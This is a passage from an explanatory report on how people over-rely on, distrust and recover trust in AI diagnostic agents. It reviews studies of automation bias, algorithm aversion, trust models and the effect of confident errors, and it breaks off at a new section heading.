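Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites Moray's argument that the problem often lies in the tool's design. The reboot story is open to this objection. The vendor calls the AI's recommendation reasonable given its limited context and faults the engineer for confirming it without thinking, but the tool's design let a half-asleep person reboot every server in a city with a single button.

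### What raises the risk at night

Alberdi and colleagues describe Wickens and Dixon's view that busy operators may knowingly depend on an imperfect tool to save their attention for other tasks. People also check less when checking takes more effort. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction required extra work.

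In the reboot story, the engineer would have had to read the logs, notice that customers were unaffected and find the changed setting. People are probably more likely to skip such steps when they are tired, because sustained analysis is harder, but none of these experiments tested people who had just been woken up.

The evidence on time pressure is less straightforward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined medical experts who made an estimate from tissue images and then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice. In another 29, right advice led an expert to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried. These figures are descriptive and come from a small number of reversals. If they carry over to on-call work, hurried engineers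 may not accept wrong diagnoses more often but may do more damage when they do, for example by rebooting every server without trying one first.

Operators are also more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they have never seen the aid fail. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once (5%). The length of the good record made no clear difference. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. A team that has just adopted an agent may therefore be prone to this error after only a handful of correct diagnoses.

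When people see an AI system's recommendation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that people rely less on the system when they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, physicians received AI suggestions while still forming hypotheses, and the researchers noted a sign of overreliance.

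Diagnostic agents like iLert's aim to finish before the engineer starts, which is the riskier order. An engineer who formed an opinion first would be better protected against wrong diagnoses but would lose some of the time the agent saves. Alberdi and colleagues warn that requiring a step like this can backfire by adding to the time pressure on the operator.

### Experts make these errors too

Alberdi and colleagues studied expert clinicians, who have more experience and more at stake than students in a laboratory. The clinicians read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks areas that might be cancer. The software is meant only to draw attention to areas a reader might overlook. Earlier studies had found that it either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for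 other readers on other cases, which an average can hide.

The researchers suggest several ways the software could lead an expert to miss a cancer. A reader may search unmarked areas less carefully, having learned that they are usually healthy, or require stronger signs before recalling a patient whose image has no mark. A reader may also spend so much time dismissing false marks that the search suffers. Only some of these involve too much trust, and the researchers found harmful effects even among readers who said they distrusted the software. Similarly, an engineer who considers a diagnostic agent unreliable may still skip the services its post does not mention.

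*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives results by experience level from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
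|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost about 37 percentage points. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures show how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

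Other studies have found smaller effects or none. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to review the advice carefully.

People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. On-call engineers are experts doing their own job, so they may be less prone to automation bias than the students in the flight simulation.

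### Wrong advice from language models

Two recent trials tested how physicians respond to advice from a language model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes the first, in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model). The researchers randomly assigned them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though everyone in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, so the average difference probably understates the effect on those who read the flawed advice.

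*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, gave 72 physicians with AI training ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. Three of the cases came with seriously flawed recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgments of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

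The result suggests that physicians who saw only the recommendations accepted some errors they could have recognized. It does not show how much the flawed recommendations harmed the physicians' performance, because every physician received some. The two trials also do not show whether language models mislead people more than older tools do. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, because fluent text can make an answer seem more certain than is justified, but found no study that tested it directly.

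### From accepting an error to rejecting the tool

An engineer who accepts an agent's diagnoses too readily may be more likely to reject them later, because errors do more harm when they go unchecked. Checking a wrong diagnosis takes some time, but acting on it without checking may mean rebooting healthy servers while the real fault continues. Colleagues see the mistake in the incident channel and may read about it again in the postmortem. The engineer and those colleagues then have a strong reason to refuse the agent's next diagnosis.

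Researchers have measured only part of this chain. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students' trust in the aid rose while its diagnoses were right and fell sharply after the first wrong one. But most students caught that error, including 19 of the 22 who had first seen 20 correct diagnoses, and the simulation stopped before the other three faced any consequences. Seeing the aid fail was apparently enough to lower trust. The researchers did not compare the trust of students who followed the wrong diagnosis with that of students who caught it, so the experiment can't show whether following it lowers trust more.

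These students also did not reject the aid after it failed. Those who saw it fail at the start later checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had seen no failure. The students who had seen a failure kept checking at that rate even as their trust slowly recovered. But checking was quick in the simulation. Engineers who need much longer to check a diagnosis might stop using the agent instead.

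There is no direct evidence here that public embarrassment reduces trust. Manzey and colleagues' experiment did not test it, and Skitka's experiment with pairs measured errors but not later trust. Embarrassment could even preserve trust in the agent, if an engineer who knows that they skipped the check blames themselves instead. The argument also assumes that the engineer already trusted the agent. Skitka's students underrated their aid and some of the mammogram readers distrusted their software, yet both groups made errors when using them. An engineer who confirmed the reboot out of exhaustion may also have had little trust in the agent beforehand.

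## How people lower their trust after an error

Trust in a tool carries over from one use to the next. An engineer who has seen an agent blame the wrong release will remember it when reading the agent's next post, and one correct diagnosis may not be enough to restore their trust. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tracked trust by asking people how much they trust a machine after each trial of a task.

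### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could operate each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked, then dropped steeply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed to respond accurately.

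Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Because trust depends partly on its earlier value, it can stay low after a faulty pump is working again. In a 1992 doctoral thesis supervised by Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

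Whether people switched to manual control depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people took over when they trusted the automatic controller less than their own ability to do the job by hand. In Lee's thesis, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers.

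The same loss of trust can therefore lead one engineer to stop using an agent while another keeps using it. Someone who wrote the failing service may go straight to the logs, but someone who joined the company last month may still read the agent's post.

In *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation* (1998), Cafarelli had US Air Force pilots fly a simulated F-16 with a missile warning sensor that gave false alarms at three different rates. The more false alarms there were, the less the pilots trusted the sensor and the less automation they wanted. But even pilots who expressed little trust preferred to keep some automation on, which Cafarelli attributes partly to the difficulty and danger of the task. On-call engineers usually have a better alternative than these pilots did, because they can investigate outages themselves, as they did before agents existed.

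Distrust can also make a tool less useful while people are still using it. Lee found that participants monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. For an engineer, this extra monitoring would use up some of the time the agent saves.

### How much one answer changes trust

Lee and Moray's participants experienced only two faults. Yang and colleagues studied much more frequent errors by giving 75 people a memory test with an automated aid. Each person looked at 150 pictures. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

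| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Among 30 people who worked with a four-legged robot on construction-like tasks, trust rose after the robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed.

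In the memory test, trust fell most, by 5.0 points out of 100, when people had the right answer and gave it up on the aid's advice. It fell by 3.7 points when they kept their right answer. Manzey and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison. The difference was only 1.3 points, but little was at stake, since a wrong answer cost at most part of a small bonus. An engineer who had rolled back a healthy release during an outage on an agent's advice would probably react more strongly.

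An error may also lower trust more when the operator could have done the task alone. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that people trusted an automated aid less when it failed on tasks they found easy. The memory test offers weaker support, because the difference it found could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Among people who ended up with the wrong answer after wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if their first choice had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong. The evidence is stronger for right advice that led to a right answer, after which trust rose by 1.9 points if the person's first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 points if it had been right.

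If this carries over to on-call work, an agent gains little trust by naming an obvious cause correctly but loses a lot by getting one wrong. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that such errors do happen.

### The expectation that machines do not err

People may react strongly to a machine's errors because they expected almost none. Human-factors researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

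Students who learned why the aid might err, however, trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A team that hears only that "AI sometimes makes mistakes" might likewise become more forgiving of the agent whether or not it is reliable. Telling the team that the agent cannot read database metrics would probably be more useful, because engineers would then know which diagnoses to doubt.

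*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes a similar experiment, in which 91 students judged 226 Fort Sill slides with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, students were more likely to rely on it too much (a probability of 0.27) than too little (0.13). This fits the research on automation bias, since an error that people fail to notice cannot lower their trust.

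### Abandoning an algorithm that outperforms people

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and forecast how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, or saw no results. They then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

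Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and a person's had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. It appeared again in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

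The researchers call this algorithm aversion and link it to a loss of confidence in the model. In the first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts differed less, at 2.70 for those who had seen no results and 2.47 for those who had seen only their own, and that difference could be due to chance.

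When participants lost confidence in the model, they were partly correcting an overestimate. Those who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, it did so about 18% of the time. Those who had seen the model's results guessed 28%, which was still too high. Their mistake was to bet on their own forecasts, which came that close only about 14% of the time. An engineer can make the same mistake by correctly noticing that an agent is worse than its vendor promised, but assuming without evidence that they would do better alone.

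In the airline task, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people got about two. They overestimated themselves as well as the model, and they did not expect the model to be perfect. Inflated expectations of machines are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for algorithm aversion.

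Beliefs about learning may also contribute to the loss of trust. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People who believe this have reason to expect a machine to repeat an error that a person would learn to avoid. A diagnostic agent that repeats a wrong diagnosis a week after the team corrected it would confirm that belief.

### When people prefer the algorithm

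Other experiments seem to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the weight people gave the advice, meaning how far they moved from their first estimate toward it. Someone who guesses 140 pounds, is advised 160 and revises to 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

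In each task, participants gave more weight to advice from the supposed algorithm than to advice from people. When they guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, the algorithm's advice received a weight of 45%, compared with 30% for advice from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of a song's chart position, and 38% and 26% for predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

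People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security experts, who relied on the advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Both conditions apply to on-call engineers, who are experts choosing between the agent's judgment and their own.

These findings are compatible with the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues point out that people in those studies who had seen no results chose the model more often than their own judgement. People may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it err. If so, a team's enthusiasm for a new agent is weak evidence that the team will keep using it after a bad diagnosis.

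Seeing errors does not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues had 1,511 people predict whether couples who met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions, saw those of an AI system that was about 79% accurate, and could then revise their own. Half of the groups also learned the true outcome after each case.

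Those who learned the outcomes gave the AI's advice more weight, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, even though they could see every error it made. Explanations of how the AI had reached its predictions had no reliable effect. But when people had moved toward the AI's prediction and their own first guess turned out to be better, they gave its advice less weight in the next case. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the overall increase.

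One likely reason trust rose here but fell in the 2015 studies is that the dating AI appeared to be right more often. Its predictions were about a yes-or-no outcome and usually favored the correct answer. The business school model predicted a percentile and missed by about 23 points on average, so people saw it miss almost every time.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had to accept or reject the model for a whole round, whereas Ahn and colleagues' participants could take a little of the advice each time. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), supports this second reason, because people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

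Engineers can often tell whether a diagnostic agent's answer is right or wrong, as with the dating AI. But few on-call teams get a clear result after every incident, and muting an agent is an all-or-nothing choice, like the one in the 2015 studies.

### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these changes into a simple formula:

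trust = a / (a + b)

Here a is the total weight of good experiences and b is the total weight of bad ones. Both start at values that reflect the person's initial attitude. Each success adds w_s to a, and each failure adds w_f to b. The name comes from the beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose average is a / (a + b).

In this invented example, two engineers each start with a = 2 and b = 1, a trust of 0.67. The agent gives ten right diagnoses, each adding 1 to a, and then three wrong ones. The table compares the engineer who weights failures and successes equally with the one who weights failures four times as heavily.

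| Point in time | Trust if w_f = 1 | Trust if w_f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After ten right diagnoses | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After the first wrong one | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| After the second | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After the third | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Right diagnoses then needed to reach 0.80 | 4 | 40 |

The agent has been right in 10 of 13 cases, or 77%. The first engineer's trust is close to that figure, and the second's is far below it. If the team needs one diagnosis a week and the agent makes no further errors, the second engineer's trust will take more than nine months to return to 0.80. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 1.5% chance of giving 40 right diagnoses in a row.

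The model also predicts where trust will settle if the agent's accuracy, r, stays constant:

long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, so trust in a 90% accurate agent settles at 0.90. With w_f = 4, trust in the same agent settles at 0.69, and the agent would have to be right about 94% of the time for trust to settle at 0.80.

A steep fall in trust after an error does not prove that someone gives failures extra weight. Even with equal weights, a failure changes trust more than a success does whenever trust is above 0.5. The first engineer's trust is at 0.92, so one more right diagnosis would raise it by less than 0.01, while a wrong one would lower it by 0.07. Some of the asymmetry in the experiments may therefore arise because people's trust was already fairly high.

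### What weights people actually use

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people, each of whom completed 100 trials with simulated drones that flagged possible threats. The failure weight was larger than the success weight for most participants. Guo and Yang plotted the weights as distributions and gave no averages, so there is no typical pair to replace 1 and 4.

In Yang and colleagues' memory test, average trust after 40 trials was 57 out of 100 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then, the long-run formula implies that a failure weighed roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. With a weight of 2, the engineer's trust would fall to 0.63 after the three errors, and 16 right diagnoses would bring it back to 0.80. The factor of 4 is harsher than the average reaction in this low-stakes test, but it might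 suit someone who had lost an hour of an outage to each error.

The model predicted the 39 people's trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. It was helped by using each person's own ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. It did not suit the participants whose trust swung widely from trial to trial or the four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

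Several of the trust model's assumptions don't hold for diagnostic agents. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's accuracy never changes, but a vendor may replace an agent's underlying AI model overnight. They also assume that every result is a clear success or failure and that the person learns which it was immediately. But a diagnosis may be half right, and the team may not find out until the postmortem.

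In the model, the order of events doesn't affect the final trust level. If the three errors came first, the second engineer's trust would drop to 0.13 and then climb to the same 0.48 after ten correct diagnoses. A real engineer might have muted the agent at 0.13 and never seen those ten diagnoses.

### When people stop seeing the tool succeed

An experiment with a delivery robot shows how this can keep trust low. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 people in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine on its own, which succeeded 75% of the time, or steered it themselves. The study used these choices and their outcomes to estimate when each person's trust was high or low.

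A successful delivery changed low trust to high with a probability of 0.21, but low trust always stayed low when people steered the robot themselves. People with low trust sent the robot out alone only about half the time, so their chance of regaining high trust through a success was about 8% per trial (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21).

Their caution was reasonable under the scoring rules. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, for an average gain of 12.5 points, whereas steering always earned 30. But the same process could keep trust low after a robot had improved enough to be worth using. Likewise, an engineer who has muted an agent sees none of its correct diagnoses, so their trust may stay as low as it was after the last error, even if the vendor has fixed the problem.

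## Why a confident error does more damage than a hesitant one

Guo and Yang's model of trust gives every failure the same weight, whether or not the diagnosis was hedged, but the difference matters for diagnostic agents. An engineer who checks a hedged diagnosis and finds it wrong has lost some time. If the diagnosis sounded certain, the engineer has also learned that the agent's confident diagnoses can be wrong, which affects how they read every later confident report.

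### What a confidence label saves

Two invented agents each diagnose 100 incidents and get 70 right:

| Agent | Marked sure | Right among these | Marked unsure | Right among these | Diagnoses to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 57 (95%) | 40 | 13 (33%) | 40 |
| D | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0 | Not applicable | 100 |

An engineer who relies on Agent C's labels checks only the 40 unsure diagnoses and catches 27 of the 30 errors, but acts on the other three wrong diagnoses without checking them. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 40 checks take 10 hours. Agent D's labels don't help the engineer choose which diagnoses to check, so the engineer has to check all 100, which takes 25 hours.

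A hesitant error from Agent C doesn't disrupt this routine, because the engineer was going to check the diagnosis anyway and expected about two in three such diagnoses to be wrong. A confident error is evidence that the "sure" label is unreliable. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether "sure" means right 95% of the time or only 70%. A wrong diagnosis marked sure is six times as likely if the true figure is 70% (30% against 5%), while a right one is only about 1.36 times as likely if the true figure is 95% (95% against 70%). It therefore takes about six right diagnoses marked sure to offset one wrong one.

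If three of the first ten sure diagnoses turn out wrong, the engineer has good reason to stop trusting the label. That record would occur about 1% of the time if the label were 95% reliable, and about 27% of the time if it were 70% reliable. The engineer then has to check the sure diagnoses too, which raises the number of checks from 40 to 100. Even an engineer who weighed successes and failures fairly would respond this way, so the effect adds to the general tendency to give failures extra weight.

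Confident errors may also damage an agent's reputation, as they do a person's. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding from *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) that the more strongly speakers commit themselves to a message, the more readily listeners accept it, but the more the speakers lose if it proves unreliable. Some users of AI agents react in the same way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' complaints, paraphrases one as "Confidently wrong is worse than no answer at all." However, unwarranted certainty made up only 3.6% of the complaints.

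### A betting game with a simulated AI

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested the effect of confident errors. Paid online participants each saw 60 questions with an AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The questions were invented and lacked a key piece of information, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely on the score and their experience with it.

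The AI was a simulation that was right 70% of the time on ordinary questions. The researchers added two kinds of misleading answer:

| Kind of answer | Right or wrong | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | 45% to 85% |
| Ordinary | Wrong | 20% to 55% |
| Confident error | Wrong | 70% to 100% |
| Underconfident correct answer | Right | 10% to 40% |

On ordinary questions, every answer with a confidence score above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Someone who accepted all answers above 45% would have judged about 91% correctly. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but they were not strictly calibrated, as Dhuliawala and colleagues call them, because answers with 70% confidence were always right rather than right 70% of the time.

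The 39 people in the control group saw only ordinary questions. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary questions, then five confident errors in a row, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group soon learned to bet more and averaged 7 cents per bet, compared with 5 cents for the group that saw the confident errors. That group also judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%) and later earned less per question (4.0 cents compared with 5.2).

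The control group also saw errors, about 18 if the AI was wrong 30% of the time. Its bets rose anyway, presumably because low scores had warned participants about most of those errors. This is the experiment's best evidence that the false confidence caused the damage. It isn't conclusive, because no group saw five hesitant errors in a row, and a losing streak might lower bets regardless of the scores.

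The bets also measure something narrower than trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgment of each answer, so they could win money by correctly betting that the AI was wrong. A lower bet means they were less certain how to interpret the score, which is the kind of damage to expect from the example of Agents C and D.

Dhuliawala and colleagues calculated a standard measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for each group's questions. They found almost no difference between the groups, because five answers out of 60 have little effect on an average. A team that tracks only an agent's average calibration could therefore overlook the errors that its engineers remember.

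### How many confident errors count as "a few"

Further groups of 27 to 39 people saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors instead of five. The change in bets below compares participants' bets after question 15 with their earlier ones, and the earnings cover question 19 onward:

| Confident errors in a row | Change in bet (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings (cents) |
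|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 188 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 118 |

On this evidence, "a few" means about three to five confident errors. A single one may also have had a small effect, but that group had only 27 people, too few to reliably detect an effect that small.

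The drop in bets levelled off after five errors, but earnings kept falling. This may be because people who had seen nine confident errors began to treat a high score as a sign that the answer was wrong, so they bet fairly boldly and lost once the scores became reliable again. Only 72% of their judgments were correct up to question 40, which fits this explanation.

The table gives 86% and 90% correct judgments for the group with five errors, but the main comparison gives 78%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure may include the five misleading questions, which most participants would have got wrong. If so, the errors did less lasting harm to people's judgment than the main comparison suggests. The evidence that people bet less is more consistent.

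Five errors in a row is also unusual, since a mostly accurate agent will usually make right diagnoses between its confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test errors spread out like this. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) offers a hint that spacing matters, although its subjects were language models playing a survival game, not people. The models could pay to check a teammate's work. After one teammate failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 24% when the same two failures were far apart. People may react differently, but a team may well lose more trust if its agent fails three times in a week than if it fails three times in a year.

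### Correct answers with too little confidence

Dhuliawala and colleagues also showed 40 people five correct answers with confidence scores of 10% to 40%. These people later bet less than the control group, but the drop was smaller than after confident errors. Their earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group.

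An overly cautious agent that marked all 100 diagnoses as unsure would never make a confident error, but the engineer would still have to check all of them, as with Agent D. It would probably annoy engineers less than Agent D but save them no more time.

### Recovery and spillover to other questions

For the 45 questions after the five confident errors, the scores were as informative as before, but the bets did not recover. The group's average bet was 1.2 cents below the control group's up to question 40 and 1.5 cents below it afterward. The share of correct judgments, however, rose from 86% to 90%, close to the control group's 92%. Participants apparently relearned how to read the score but remained reluctant to bet on it. An engineer in the same position might agree with most of an agent's diagnoses and still check each one before acting.

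*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports more recovery of trust. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether the current explanation was sound or misleading. Repeated misleading explanations gradually reduced trust, and runs of sound ones helped rebuild it. These participants rated their trust, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants risked money, and people may raise a rating sooner than they would raise a bet.

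Confident errors also reduced trust in answers on other subjects. In another version of the game, participants saw a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and the AI made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants could see each question's type, but they only partly limited their distrust to the type with the errors.

If engineers generalize the same way, a few confident errors about databases will make them doubt an agent's diagnoses of network faults, even if its record there is excellent. The boundary is also less clear in an outage than in the game, because engineers often don't know whether they have a database or network problem until they finish investigating.

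### How far the game resembles on-call work

The game took 6.7 minutes on average, while a team may use an agent for months. Long gaps between incidents might let distrust fade, as Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest. But the gaps could also slow recovery, because a team may need most of a year to see 45 diagnoses.

The stakes were small, and a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost. During an outage, acting on a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than acting on a right one prevents, which would give engineers a stronger reason to be cautious. Participants also had no way to check an answer before betting, whereas an engineer can open the database metrics. Checking should reduce the harm from each confident error, but it takes time. Finally, the participants could not have had any expertise in the subject, because the questions were invented.

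The largest difference may be that participants learned the correct answer after every question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a language model and then gave a final answer. The researchers instructed some models to argue only for right answers and others to argue only for wrong ones. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time.

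A confident error may not reduce trust if nobody discovers it. On-call teams discover some errors and miss others. A rollback that fails to end an outage exposes a wrong diagnosis within minutes. But if the service recovers for another reason, the team may credit the agent and never learn of the error.

### Learning that the scores are wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied confidence scores that were slightly but consistently wrong. Participants first decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

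In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photographs without learning the correct answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. As a group, they trusted it about as much as others trusted the well-calibrated AI, and they accepted more of its wrong suggestions. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for people with the well-calibrated AI.

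In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized the problem. They accepted fewer of its wrong suggestions than the uninformed group had, but they also rejected more of its right ones. The study's rate of disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy, 8.0 points, was not significantly better than before.

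The informed participants had lowered their trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its scores. They rated the predictions 4.4 on average, compared with 5.2 in the uninformed group, although the AI was equally accurate in both. An engineer could make the same mistake after seeing an agent's confident errors. Those errors are a good reason to ignore the agent's confidence scores, but its leads may still be right as often as the team had believed. The overconfidence in this experiment was only ten points, less than any of the gaps *Blind Spots* measured in models working on computer tasks.

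Simple confidence labels have similar effects. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles and then reconsider each answer after seeing a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the quality of the suggestion, but by only 2 points when wrong suggestions had a high label or right ones had a low label. People followed wrong suggestions more readily when the label was high and rejected right ones more readily when it was low. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the gap.

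### Doubt expressed in words

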